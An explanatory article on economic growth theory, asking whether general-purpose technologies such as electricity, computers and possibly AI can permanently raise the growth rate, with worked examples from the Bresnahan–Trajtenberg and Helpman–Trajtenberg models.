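# Whether growth models of general-purpose technologies permit a permanent rise in the growth rate

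## Growth rates, income levels and general-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology is one that firms use across many sectors, that keeps improving, and that makes its users' own inventions more valuable. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) brought the concept into economic theory in *General Purpose Technologies*, and economists have since built several families of models of how such technologies affect the whole economy. In some models, a new technology leaves people richer than they would have been but growth returns to its old rate, while in others the growth rate rises permanently. The difference matters more now that artificial intelligence (AI) may be the next such technology. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist writing for the think tank Economic Innovation Group (2026), calls it plausibly the newest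 general-purpose technology.

### Growth and where it comes from

An economy's growth rate is the percentage by which its output rises in a year. Economists interested in living standards look at output per person, which is roughly income per person. Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to a total already enlarged by earlier growth. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, calculates how many years income takes to double by dividing 69 by the growth rate. Doubling takes about 35 years at 2% a year and about 23 years at 3%. According to Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, US output per person has grown by an average of about 2% a year for nearly 150 years, rising from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, adjusted for inflation.

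Output can rise because people work more hours, have more machines and buildings to work with, or get more out of the same hours and machines. Total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technology, measures the last of these as output per unit of labour and capital combined. Labour productivity is output per hour, so it also rises when a firm buys its workers better equipment.

Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists take the growth of output, subtract what the growth of labour and capital can account for, and give the name to the remainder. By Jones's accounting, output per hour in American private business grew 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013, and TFP supplied 2.0 points of that. The remainder is a rough gauge of technology, since it also picks up things like how well an economy distributes its workers and machines among firms. It can miss in the other direction too. Grossman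 and Helpman (1993), in *Endogenous Innovation in the Theory of Growth*, point out that a better technology makes new equipment worth buying, and that the standard arithmetic then credits capital with output that the invention caused. (Jones's figure of 2.0 allows for this.)

A balanced growth path is a state of a model in which all the main quantities, such as output, capital and consumption, grow at constant rates. Theorists like the concept because the long-run record of US growth looks much like such a path, and because in the standard model an economy that starts away from the path moves towards it.

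That standard model goes back to Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, and one equation carries most of it:

$$Y = A\,K^{\beta}N^{1-\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ capital, $N$ labour, $A$ the level of technology (the model's TFP), and $\beta$ a number between 0 and 1. Because $\beta$ is below 1, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. If households save more, firms install more machines and income grows faster for a while, but the returns shrink until saving is just enough to keep capital growing in step with technology and the workforce. On the balanced growth path, income per person grows at the growth rate of $A$ divided by $1-\beta$, which does not depend on the saving rate. As Lucas puts it, a thrifty society ends up wealthier than an impatient one, but it does not grow faster. With his American value of 0.75 for $1-\beta$, technology that improves by 1.5% a year gives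 income growth of 2%. The extra half point comes from the capital that better technology makes worth installing.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg define a general-purpose technology by three properties, and the electric motor has all of them. It is pervasive because it performs a generic function, continuous rotary motion, that many industries can use. It also kept improving, as electric power got cheaper and motors more efficient through the first three decades of the twentieth century. The third property, innovational complementarity, concerns the application sectors, which are industries that buy the technology as an input and do inventive work of their own. A better general-purpose technology raises the return to these sectors' research, and better research by these sectors raises the return to improving the technology.

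Innovational complementarity is the least obvious of the three, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) illustrates it with the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and all the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use. Most of the first factory owners to buy electric motors replaced the steam engine with one and kept the shafts and belts. Later, some gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine. Until each machine had its own motor, managers could not arrange the floor in the order of the work, run a travelling crane in the space the shafts had taken up, or stop one department without stopping the rest.

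The saving on power was real but tiny. Fuel or purchased electricity made up between about 0.5% and 3% of the cost of production, so a typical saving of 20 to 25% on coal cut total costs by less than 1%. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output in the rearranged factories often rose 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Those manufacturers were describing their own decision to electrify, so the figures probably overstate the benefit. Even if the true gains were much smaller, they would still far exceed the saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power.

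Electrifying American factories took decades. According to Devine's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity that drove factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. A technology whose value depends on its users' inventions spreads slowly, which is one reason its effect on growth is hard to judge while it is happening.

### Level effects, surges, growth effects and acceleration

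In an economy where income starts at 100 and grows 2% a year, a new technology might have any of three effects.

On path A, the technology adds 20% to income, phased in evenly over ten years. Growth is about 3.9% a year for that decade and then returns to 2%. On path B, growth rises to 3% immediately and stays there permanently. On path C, growth is 2% in the first year and then rises by 0.05 percentage points every year indefinitely.

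| Year | No new technology | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 146 | 134 | 125 |
| 20 | 149 | 178 | 181 | 163 |
| 30 | 181 | 217 | 243 | 224 |
| 50 | 269 | 323 | 438 | 488 |

Path A is a level effect. Income ends up permanently higher than it would have been, by 20% in year 10 and by the same 20% in year 50, but its growth rate returns to the old value. The ten fast years are the surge, the temporary period of faster growth in which the economy achieves the level effect. Path B is a growth effect, a permanent rise in the long-run growth rate. Its lead over the economy without the technology keeps widening: 10% after ten years, 63% after fifty. Path C is an acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising instead of settling at a new value. (Economists often use the word more loosely, for any pickup in growth.)

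Lucas uses the terms "level effect" and "growth effect", and complained that even sophisticated discussions confused them. His example shows how hard it is to get lasting fast growth from a level effect. If a government removes an inefficiency that reduces output by 5%, which is enormous by the standards of economic policy, and the gain arrives over ten years, annual growth rises by half a percentage point for those ten years and then returns to its earlier rate.

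*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example of an invention with only a level effect. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting it, but the extra growth ended once the market was saturated. General-purpose technologies have produced larger surges. According to Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, past ones raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. That adds up to a gain of roughly 10% to 35%, so the 20% on path A is an ordinary size, though it arrives a little faster.

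Some forecasts for AI have nearly the shape of path A, at a much smaller scale. In Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), the boost to growth from AI that generates text, images and code peaks at 0.2 percentage points a year in 2032, then fades as adoption saturates. Output is 1.5% higher in 2035 and 3.7% higher in 2075. Growth remains slightly higher, by less than 0.04 percentage points a year, because the mix of industries shifts.

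Economic growth has accelerated over the long run. Jones reports that income per person in Western Europe and the United States grew by roughly 0.1% a year between 1000 and 1820, by 1.24% between 1820 and 1900, and by 1.94% between 1900 and 2006. The steadiness of American growth since 1870 therefore does not prove that the rate cannot change.

### Why early data cannot tell the paths apart

After ten years, path A is ahead of path B, 146 to 134, and path C, which ends highest, is barely distinguishable from an economy where nothing has happened. Path B catches up with path A only in the nineteenth year. The size of the early gain is therefore a poor guide to long-run income, and a path with a larger early gain may even end lower.

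Watching the growth rate instead of the level does not help much. Path B produces 3% growth in its first ten years, but so does a technology that adds just over 10% to income over those years and then stops. The two growth rates differ only from year eleven. A slower technology that added about 22% over twenty years would match path B for that whole period.

Actual growth also varies from year to year. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) model this problem formally in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*. Some shocks in their model permanently shift the level of productivity and others shift its trend growth rate, but forecasters see only the combined effect. Their best strategy is to adjust their estimate of trend growth each year by a fixed fraction of the latest forecast error. With the benchmark fraction of 0.115, this rule closely tracks what American forecasters believed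 in the 1970s and 1990s. In the example, however, it produces a higher estimate for the path with lower long-run growth. After ten years, a forecaster who started from 2% would put long-run growth at about 3.3% on path A, where it is actually 2%, and at about 2.7% on path B, where it is actually 3%.

The historical record in Edge and colleagues is hardly more encouraging. Productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, but the White House's Council of Economic Advisers took until 1979 to cut its estimate of the trend from 2.8% to 1.5%. Growth picked up again in the mid-1990s, but the Council's estimate was still 1.3% in 1999 and jumped to 2.0% only in 2000. By early 2004 the average professional forecaster expected long-run growth of 2.6%, but Syverson dates the end of the boom to that year, and labour productivity grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. Forecasters had taken about half of the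 surge to recognise it, and then expected it to last longer than it did.

The same uncertainty applies to current figures. Syverson puts American labour productivity growth at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives a similar rate for the year to the third quarter of 2026. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) looked at both labour productivity and TFP, which has grown only modestly, and found no strong evidence yet of a shift to a high-growth period. They did see a resemblance to the mixed signals at the start of the late-1990s surge. Evidence of a shift would still not have shown whether the economy was on path A or path B.

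### Two questions to put to a model

Since the data take decades to separate the paths, much of the argument has to run through models, and two questions sort them.

In Solow's equation, path A needs a single rise of about 15% in $A$, the level of technology, after which extra capital brings the gain in income to 20%. An invention that makes every factory more productive once can cause that rise. Path B needs the growth rate of $A$ to go from 1.5% to 2.25% a year and stay there. For that, an invention must change the process that produces improvements, and a model has to include a mechanism for that change.

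A general-purpose technology permanently raises the growth rate if growth stays higher after the technology has finished spreading and no further technology arrives. The test excludes further arrivals because a steady succession of technologies can sustain growth without raising its rate. If each technology raises the level of income by 22% over a decade, and the next starts as the last one finishes, income grows by 2% a year. Each technology has only a level effect, but growth continues as long as the series does. It speeds up only if the technologies arrive more often or have larger effects.

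History offers something close to both cases. England got the heavy plough, the windmill and the printing press, but had no persistent growth in income per person between 1300 and 1680. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, follows the historian Joel Mokyr's explanation that nobody understood why the techniques worked, so improvements soon ran out and each breakthrough ended in a plateau. Since the Industrial Revolution the breakthroughs have kept coming, and growth of 1 to 2% a year has become normal in industrial countries. But electrification and the computer did not raise the American rate by much. Jones puts it at 2.06% between 1900 and 1950 and 2.16% between 1950 and 2007. Growth might have slowed without them. If so, an AI that was only the next technology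 in the series would keep income growing at about 2%, and people living through the surge it caused could easily mistake that surge for path B.

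## 1992–1995: Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model of one technology and its users

The first formal model of a general-purpose technology does not include a growth rate for the whole economy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg circulated it in 1992 and published it in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995. They were mainly interested in incentives, and asked how much research the maker of a technology such as the microchip will do, how much its customers will do, and why both stop too early. Their answer depends on feedback between the two kinds of research, which later writers have often taken as a reason to expect faster growth.

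### Two sides that respond to each other

Makers of personal computers are an application sector. They buy chips of quality $z$ at a price $w$, and they choose how far to develop their own technology, $T_a$, which might stand for the effective speed of their computers. They choose $T_a$ to maximise

$$\pi^a(w,z,T_a)-C^a(T_a)$$

where $\pi^a$ is the sector's payoff before research costs and $C^a$ is the research spending it takes to reach $T_a$. Better chips and better computers both raise the payoff, dearer chips lower it, and each further improvement in the computers costs more than the one before.

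Innovational complementarity is a statement about a cross-derivative of this payoff:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \pi^a}{\partial z\,\partial T_a}>0$$

A better chip makes each additional unit of the users' own technology worth more to them. A chip can be useful without having this effect. If a new chip only cut each computer maker's bill by a fixed sum, profits would rise, but the makers would have no new reason to do research. Cheaper coal power was an improvement of that kind for factory owners, while the electric motor gave them a reason to redesign the factory.

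A numerical example makes the model easier to follow. Suppose the users' payoff is $10T+0.5zT$ and their research costs $T^2/2$. One more unit of $T$ then brings in $10+0.5z$ and costs $T$, so they stop at

$$T=10+0.5z$$

This is their reaction function, the rule that gives their best choice for each quality of chip. In the general model its slope is

$$\frac{dT_a}{dz}=\frac{\pi^a_{zT}}{C^a_{TT}-\pi^a_{TT}}$$

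where subscripts mark derivatives. The top of the fraction is the complementarity. The bottom adds up how fast research gets more expensive and how fast its payoff tails off, so strong diminishing returns make for a flat reaction. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg mention in a footnote that a better chip might also make the users' research cheaper to carry out, and leave this out because it would not change their analysis.

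On the other side is a single producer, which earns its margin over cost on every chip that any sector buys and pays for the research that raises $z$. Users with better technology of their own buy more chips and will pay more for quality, so the producer's reaction function slopes upward as well. (This takes an extra assumption, that the users' gains carry over into their demand for chips.) In the example the producer's rule mirrors the users':

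$$z=10+0.5T$$

Both rules hold at once only when $z$ and $T$ each equal 20. Neither side then wants to change anything, so the market is in equilibrium. If the reaction functions are curves instead of straight lines, they usually cross at least twice, at a low level of technology and at a high one. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg examine the best of the market equilibria, so their criticism of markets does not depend on the economy being stuck at a worse one.

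### Too little, too late

Suppose the users in the example went a little further and raised $T$ from 20 to 21. They would lose 0.5, because the extra research costs slightly more than it earns them. The producer would gain 10, because better computers sell more chips. The users have no reason to do it, since the 10 goes to somebody else, and the producer holds back for the same reason. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this the vertical externality. (An externality is an effect on others that the decision-maker does not count.)

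Ending the producer's monopoly would not solve the problem, because no single price gives both the producer and its users the right incentive to do research. If chips sell at cost, users have the right incentive but the producer has none. Any higher price gives the producer a reason to improve the chip but takes away part of the users' reward. A producer that could charge each customer the most that customer would pay would earn the full social return on better chips, leaving users nothing for their own inventions. People in the semiconductor industry were then asking for stronger intellectual property protection and looser antitrust rules. For this reason, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg objected to judging such measures by their effect on chipmakers alone.

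The horizontal externality runs between users who may never deal with each other. The first transistors went into hearing aids, then into radios, and later into televisions and computers. Each new group of buyers gave producers a reason to improve the component, and every other group got the improvement too. Quality is therefore a public good for the users, and each may hope that someone else will pay for it. The US Defense Department paid for much of it in the 1950s and 1960s by ordering components well beyond what the industry could then make and taking on part of the risk. The Bell telephone companies and IBM also paid for much of it.

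Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove that chip quality and every sector's own technology would be higher than in the market under a planner who sells chips at cost and counts everyone's payoff. At least as many sectors would use the chip. The proof assumes that the producer's gain from a small rise in quality is no larger than the users' combined gain. This assumption is plausible but not certain, and they think the result may hold without it. The market's shortfalls also reinforce each other. When the chip is worse, users do less research, which shrinks the market for the chip, and some sectors stop using it altogether.

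If a chipmaker and one application sector signed a binding contract over research, both would do more research, and everybody outside the contract would benefit too. Because outsiders benefit, each sector would rather have the others make the commitment, so too few firms sign such contracts.

Contracts also require the two sides to have heard of each other. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, considers the case where they have not. Suppose an invention costs 10 to make, is worth 8 by itself, and would bring its inventor another 5 if combined with some second invention from a different industry. The inventor should make it only if they see at least a 40% chance of finding that partner. Often nobody can judge the chance, because the partner's product does not exist yet. Once one of the two inventions is on the market, the other inventor can study it, so progress may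 have to wait for somebody to go first. The inventor who has to pay for that first step may not foresee the large gains from sharing a technology, even though they are clear in hindsight.

### Taking turns

In the model so far, everyone chooses only once. To extend it over time, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg adopted a framework from Maskin and Tirole's *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III* (1987), in which two competing firms take turns setting their output and each keeps its choice for two periods. Each firm reacts only to the other's current output, but it anticipates the other's reply and multiplies profits one period away by a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

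In the adapted version, the players are the producer and its users, and a period is the time needed to develop the next generation of a product. The assumption that players take turns fits a producer and its users better than it fits rivals, because a computer maker cannot finish a machine before the chip exists. Each chip stays current for two periods, one in which the users develop their products around it and one in which the producer develops its successor. Intel brought out new microprocessors in 1982, 1985 and 1989, so one period might be a year and a half or two years.

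Maskin and Tirole prove that exactly one equilibrium has straight-line reaction functions when the profit function is a simple quadratic. The two firms converge to a steady state from any starting point because both slopes are smaller than 1 in absolute value. The equation for the slope also has a solution above 1, under which outputs would never settle, but Maskin and Tirole rule it out as an equilibrium.

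In Maskin and Tirole's model, each firm cuts output when its rival expands, whereas a chipmaker and its users each improve their technology when the other does. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this difference a technicality. With quadratic payoffs they are right, because reversing the sign of the interaction does not change the size of the reaction functions' slopes. For other payoffs they rely on a generalisation by Dana and Montrucchio. As Maskin and Tirole describe it, that work shows that an equilibrium exists and what it looks like as the discount factor $\delta$ approaches zero. This does not establish that the players converge. Dana and Montrucchio also confine every choice to a bounded set, so quality could not rise for ever in their model.

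The steady state is higher when $\delta$ is higher, but growth still stops there. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg interpret $\delta$ as a measure of how well each side can foresee what the other will develop. When $\delta$ is zero, each side acts as if the other's technology will not change, and both follow the rules of the one-shot model. In the numerical example, quality and users' technology settle at 20 with no foresight and at about 28 as $\delta$ approaches 1. Exchanging technical plans could therefore be very valuable. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also say that larger values at each step mean faster growth on the way to the steady state.

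Now suppose an outside discovery lowers the cost of developing each unit of chip quality by 3. The producer's rule becomes $z=13+0.5T$, and the users' rule doesn't change. With no foresight, the two sides take turns as follows.

| Round | Quality $z$ | Rise in $z$ | Users' technology $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | | 20 |
| 1 | 23 | 3 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 23.75 | 0.75 | 21.88 |
| 3 | 23.94 | 0.19 | 21.97 |
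| End | 24 | 0 | 22 |

Each rise is a quarter of the one before, because a change in quality passes through both reaction functions and each halves it. The discovery itself raises quality by 3 units, and the feedback adds 1 more. Growth occurs only while quality moves from its old level to its new one.

In practice, adjustment probably takes longer than the timing of new chips suggests, because users do most of the work. In *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge*, Bresnahan (2002) reports that buyers of information technology spent roughly three to ten times as much on technical invention as sellers did. Working out new business uses and reorganising firms around them cost several times more again. In large organisations, early adopters typically struggled for about five years before the rest began to copy them, and the copying took perhaps another five.

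### When the feedback does not die out

The steady state depends on the slopes. What follows is a reading of the model and not something Bresnahan and Trajtenberg claim. If $m$ is the product of the two slopes, each rise in quality is $m$ times the previous one, and a first rise of 3 adds up to

$$\frac{3}{1-m}$$

Raising the slopes from 0.5 to 0.9 raises $m$ from 0.25 to 0.81 and the total from 4 to nearly 16. It also makes the surge much longer. If each side needs two years for a new generation, 90% of the rise takes about 40 years, long enough to be mistaken for a growth effect.

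There is no steady state at $m=1$. The example reaches this point if the two sides sign one of the binding contracts described above and maximise their joint payoff, because each then counts the other's gain as its own, which doubles both slopes to 1. The rules from before the discovery would become $T=10+z$ and $z=10+T$, and no pair of numbers satisfies both. Quality then rises by 20 in every round, without limit. This result depends partly on the round numbers used, since slightly steeper research costs would restore the steady state. But the model's assumptions alone do not guarantee that the process stops. The comparison with a planner assumes that some finite level of quality is best, which is not true in this case.

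Quality can improve forever while its growth rate falls. A rise of 20 per round is 100% growth when quality is 20 but only 2% once quality has reached 1,000. With straight-line reactions, quality can grow at a steady percentage only if $m$ is above 1. If $m$ is 1.2, growth approaches 20% per round. Even then, the discovery that made quality cheaper would not change the long-run growth rate. It would raise the path of quality by a fixed proportion, which is a level effect. The new technology would raise the long-run rate only if it made the reactions steeper, by strengthening the complementarity or by slowing the rise in research costs.

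Long-run growth also depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Suppose a 1% improvement in chips leads users to improve their own technology by some fixed percentage, and a 1% improvement in users' technology leads chipmakers to improve chips by some fixed percentage. If the two percentages multiply to exactly 1, quality grows at a constant rate, and a discovery that makes chips cheaper to improve raises that rate permanently. If the product is slightly below 1, growth fades away, and if it is slightly above 1, growth keeps accelerating. A permanent growth effect in this case is therefore a knife-edge result, meaning that it holds only if a parameter has one exact value.

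$m$ rises with the number of sectors that use the technology. If the producer's rule gives a weight of 0.1 to each sector's technology, and each sector follows $T=10+0.5z$, five sectors give $m=0.25$, ten give 0.5 and twenty give 1. Each new sector strengthens the feedback for all the others, so pervasiveness does more than multiply the benefits of a fixed invention. Once there are no sectors left to join, $m$ rises only if something else about the technology or its users changes.

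### What the authors infer about growth

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg acknowledge that their treatment of growth is limited. Their partial equilibrium analysis covers one technology and its users and leaves out the rest of the economy, including wages, saving and the total supply of researchers. They argue that a leading technology eventually spreads so widely that it and its users make up a large part of the economy. Growth can then be thought of as the creation of rents, meaning payoffs to the producer and the users, and they infer aggregate growth from what they call "rent accounting".

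For one application sector, the gain from a round of improvement is

$$\Delta\Pi=\big[\pi^g_z\Delta z+\pi^a_T\Delta T\big]+\big[\pi^g_T\Delta T+\pi^a_z\Delta z\big]+\big(\pi^g_{zT}+\pi^a_{zT}\big)\Delta z\,\Delta T-\Delta C^g-\Delta C^a$$

where $g$ marks the producer and $a$ the users. The first bracket is what each side earns from its own improvement. The second is what each side earns from the other's, and the cross-derivative term that follows is an extra gain that exists only because both improved. In the first round of the example the net gain is about 53. Spillovers from one side to the other account for 45 of that and the joint term for 4.5, which leaves only 3.4 for each side's return on its own research after costs. A firm that looked only at its own books would miss most of the benefit. The gain then falls to about 13 in the second round and 3 in the third.

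To connect these rents with productivity statistics, the authors put them into a standard equation for the growth of total factor productivity. In simplified notation:

$$f=\lambda+\beta_g C^g+\beta_A C^A+\beta_{gA}\,C^g C^A$$

Here $f$ is productivity growth, $\lambda$ is the part that does not come from this research, and $C^g$ and $C^A$ are the research spending of the producer and of all users combined. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected $\beta_g$ to be much larger than $\beta_A$, because a better chip helps every sector, while a better hearing aid mostly helps people who make hearing aids. If so, growth depends on who does the research as well as how much is done. They did not estimate the equation, and noted that it would be hard to identify all the application sectors and find data on their research.

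The coefficient $\beta_{gA}$ measures innovational complementarity, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe as the force that drives growth in the model. They expect the coefficient to be high early in a technology's era and to fall later as diminishing returns set in, and its decline "should herald the end" of the technology's role as an engine of growth. Even if the coefficient is constant, the equation implies that the technology eventually stops driving growth. In the steady state there are no further upgrades, so spending on them is zero and productivity growth returns to $\lambda$.

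### Whether this makes an engine of growth

The paper's title puts "engines of growth" in quotation marks and ends with a question mark, and the model supports a modest version of the phrase. A general-purpose technology can drive growth for as long as its era lasts, possibly for decades, and feedback between the technology and its users makes the total gain larger than the original invention would have produced alone. The published analysis contains no mechanism that makes the economy grow faster after the era ends.

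Bresnahan's later work fits this reading. In his 2002 paper, sustained productivity growth comes from exploiting a series of new technologies. Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, describe an uneven series of this kind in office computing. IBM's mainframes first contributed a great deal to growth, but progress slowed while IBM's dominance kept out alternatives. The second spurt needed different technology, and came when minicomputers and workstations, which firms had developed for other customers, became good enough to compete.

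*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and existential risk from advanced AI, draws a stronger conclusion from the same properties. It cites the 1995 paper for the claim that pervasiveness, improvement and complementarity give rise to increasing returns, and infers "sizeable potential for long-run growth acceleration". Increasing returns alone do not justify that inference. In the 1995 model, they mean that coordinated research by producer and users yields more than the same research done separately. That can be true on the way to a steady state, as in the example with slopes of 0.5.

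Neither $z$ nor $T$ is GDP, so a path for chip quality implies a growth rate only with an added equation linking it to output. If output were proportional to $z$ times $T$, the example's discovery would raise it from 400 to 528, a level effect of 32%. Another formula might give a gain of 5% or 100%. But as long as output depends only on the current values of $z$ and $T$, it stops growing when they do. If they never stop, the equation also determines whether the growth rate falls or stays constant. With quality rising by 20 each round, output that is proportional to quality grows ever more slowly in percentage terms, while output that gains a fixed percentage from each unit of quality grows at a constant rate.

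In models like Solow's, better technology has to raise productivity immediately. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg dropped that requirement, so in their model a new technology could spread without showing up in the statistics. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, count this as one of the model's main contributions. It also means that the definition of a general-purpose technology does not imply any particular pattern of growth. The slowdowns and surges in later models depend on additional assumptions.

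A permanent growth effect also requires an additional assumption, such as the one in *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (2025). Its model also represents the three properties, but gives each a specific mathematical form: knowledge raises the productivity of both factors of production, it accumulates, and the productivity of research is proportional to the existing stock of knowledge. Under the last assumption, a constant research effort can keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate. This assumption is much stronger than a positive cross-derivative, which only requires that better chips give their users more reason to do research.

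An addition of this sort could produce a growth effect even in the small example. In Solow's equation, income grows at 2% a year when technology in general, $A$, improves by 1.5% a year. If the growth rate of $A$ were proportional to chip quality, because researchers everywhere work with the chips, the rise in quality from 20 to 24 would lift the growth of $A$ to 1.8% a year and the growth of income to 2.4%. Both rates would stay there even though the chip had stopped improving. The chip would have become part of what Zvi Griliches called the "invention of a method of inventing". Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's footnote about cheaper research by users was a step in that direction, but they did not need to pursue it because their question was why the two sides innovate too little.

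## 1994–1998: Helpman and Trajtenberg's model of recurring technologies

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg could ignore the total supply of researchers because they were studying one technology and its customers. In a whole economy, an engineer who is designing electric motors is unavailable for other work. Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg built a model around this constraint in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, and unlike the earlier model, theirs includes a growth rate for the whole economy. They circulated the paper in 1994 and published it in 1998 in *General Purpose Technologies and Economic Growth*, a volume edited by Helpman that contains much of the early theory.

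In the model, general-purpose technologies arrive at regular intervals that nobody in the economy can change, and each is better than the last. A new technology is useless on arrival because it needs complementary inputs that firms have yet to invent.

### Components and the decision to switch

A factory could not run on electric power without motors, wiring and switches. Inputs of this kind are the technology's components. Components for one technology do not work with the next, so each technology starts with none. Output made with technology number $i$ is

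$$Y_i=m^{\,i}\left[\int_0^{n_i}x_i(j)^{\alpha}\,dj\right]^{1/\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

Here $x_i(j)$ is the quantity of component $j$, and $n_i$ is the number of different components that firms have invented so far. The factor $m$ is the size of the technological step, so with the same number of components, each technology yields $m$ times as much output as the one before. (This $m$ is unrelated to the $m$ in the earlier chip example, which was the product of two slopes.) The exponent $\alpha$ measures how well one component substitutes for another. The lower it is, the more an extra kind of component adds to output.

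If each worker makes one unit of a component, and $X$ workers divide their time equally among all the components, the equation reduces to

$$Y_i=m^{\,i}\,n_i^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}\,X$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the exponent on $n_i$ is 1, so the same workers produce twice as much with twice as many kinds of component.

Producers of final goods use whichever technology is cheaper. If the components of both generations sell at the same price, producers switch to the new technology once

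$$n_{i+1}>\frac{n_i}{m^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $m=1.5$, firms switch to the new technology when it has two-thirds as many components as the old one. If the old technology has 90, they switch when the new one reaches 60.

### The two phases

Inventing those 60 components takes labour, which inventors hire away from production. They start early because a patent on a component will earn money once firms have switched to the new technology. In phase one, therefore, the economy runs on the old technology with fewer production workers. In phase two, firms use the new technology while inventors keep adding components to it. Then the next technology arrives and the cycle starts again.

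Suppose the economy has 100 workers, each component takes four years of one person's work, and a new technology arrives every 30 years. Sixteen people do research in phase one and eight in phase two. (In the model, firms' decisions determine these numbers, and they change more gradually.)

| Year | People in research | Components for the new technology | Output | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
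| 0, before arrival | 8 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0, after arrival | 16 | 0 | 91 | 100 |
| 15, before the switch | 16 | 60 | 91 | 100 |
| 15, after the switch | 8 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 8 | 70 | 117 | 117 |
| 30 | 8 | 90 | 150 | 150 |

Output falls by 9% at the start because the number of people in production drops from 92 to 84, and it stays at that level for 15 years. Firms switch when the two technologies are equally good, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. Output recovers at that point only because eight people return to production. Productivity rises by 50% afterwards, as the new technology gains more components than it needed to displace the old one.

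The depth of the slump depends on the model's parameter values. Helpman and Trajtenberg had no general formula for how the cycle responds to each parameter, so they simulated it over a wide range of values and analysed the results statistically. They conclude that output and productivity grow slowly or even decline in phase one, and that growth starts in earnest only in phase two.

GDP falls in the example even if statisticians count researchers' pay as investment. Component makers have some monopoly power, so they charge $1/\alpha$ times their costs, which is twice the wage here. A worker who moves from production to research therefore stops making goods worth twice the wage and starts producing an investment valued at the wage. GDP then drops by about 4% instead of 9%. A more realistic markup would make the drop even smaller.

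Helpman and Trajtenberg find that real wages stagnate in phase one while the share of profits in GDP falls. In the example, real wages stagnate because they are a fixed fraction of what a production worker produces, and nobody is improving the old technology any more. The profit share falls from 48% to 46% because profits come from selling components, and firms are selling fewer of them. Wages and profits both rise in phase two. In an extension with two kinds of worker, skilled workers benefit as soon as the new technology arrives, because they are needed for research, while unskilled workers benefit only in phase two.

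Share prices start to recover before output does. As Petsas (2003) explains in *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth*, the stock market's real value falls sharply for much of phase one and picks up towards its end. Shares in the makers of old components lose value as the date when those components permanently stop selling gets closer. Meanwhile, inventors create new components, whose profits get closer every year. In phase two only the new components have any value, and the market rises.

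### Average growth over many cycles

In the example, each technology has 90 components by the time its successor arrives. Two successive technologies therefore differ at the same stage of their cycles only by the factor $m$. If a cycle lasts $D$ years, income after $N$ cycles is $m^N$ times its starting value, and $ND$ years have passed. The average growth rate is

$$g=\frac{\ln(m^N)}{ND}=\frac{\ln(m)}{D}$$

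The result is an instance of the general rule that long-run average growth equals the frequency of innovations times their size. Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2014) state this rule in *The Schumpeterian Model*, a draft textbook chapter on growth in which new technologies displace old ones.

With $m=1.5$ and $D=30$, growth averages about 1.35% a year. It can rise in several ways, with different effects on income. Each row below gives income after 30 years, starting from 100.

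| Year | Every technology has $m=1.5$ | First technology has $m=2$, the rest 1.5 | Every technology has $m=2$ | $m=1.5$, but one every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 150 | 200 | 200 | 225 |
| 60 | 225 | 300 | 400 | 506 |
| 90 | 338 | 450 | 800 | 1,139 |
| 120 | 506 | 675 | 1,600 | 2,563 |

A single exceptional technology with $m=2$ raises growth to 2.3% a year for its own cycle. Growth then returns to 1.35%, and income stays a third higher than it would have been. A one-off technology, however large, therefore has only a level effect. Growth remains at 2.3% only if every later technology is as large. If technologies keep their usual size but start arriving every 15 years, growth rises to 2.7% and stays there. A permanent rise in growth thus requires technologies to be permanently larger or more frequent. Helpman and Trajtenberg take both $m$ and $D$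 as given, so in their model one technology does not affect the size or timing of the next.

The faster growth in phase two is easy to mistake for a permanent rise in the growth rate. In the 30-year example, output grows by 2.7% a year from the switch in year 15 to the end of the cycle. An economy where technologies arrive twice as often has the same long-run growth rate.

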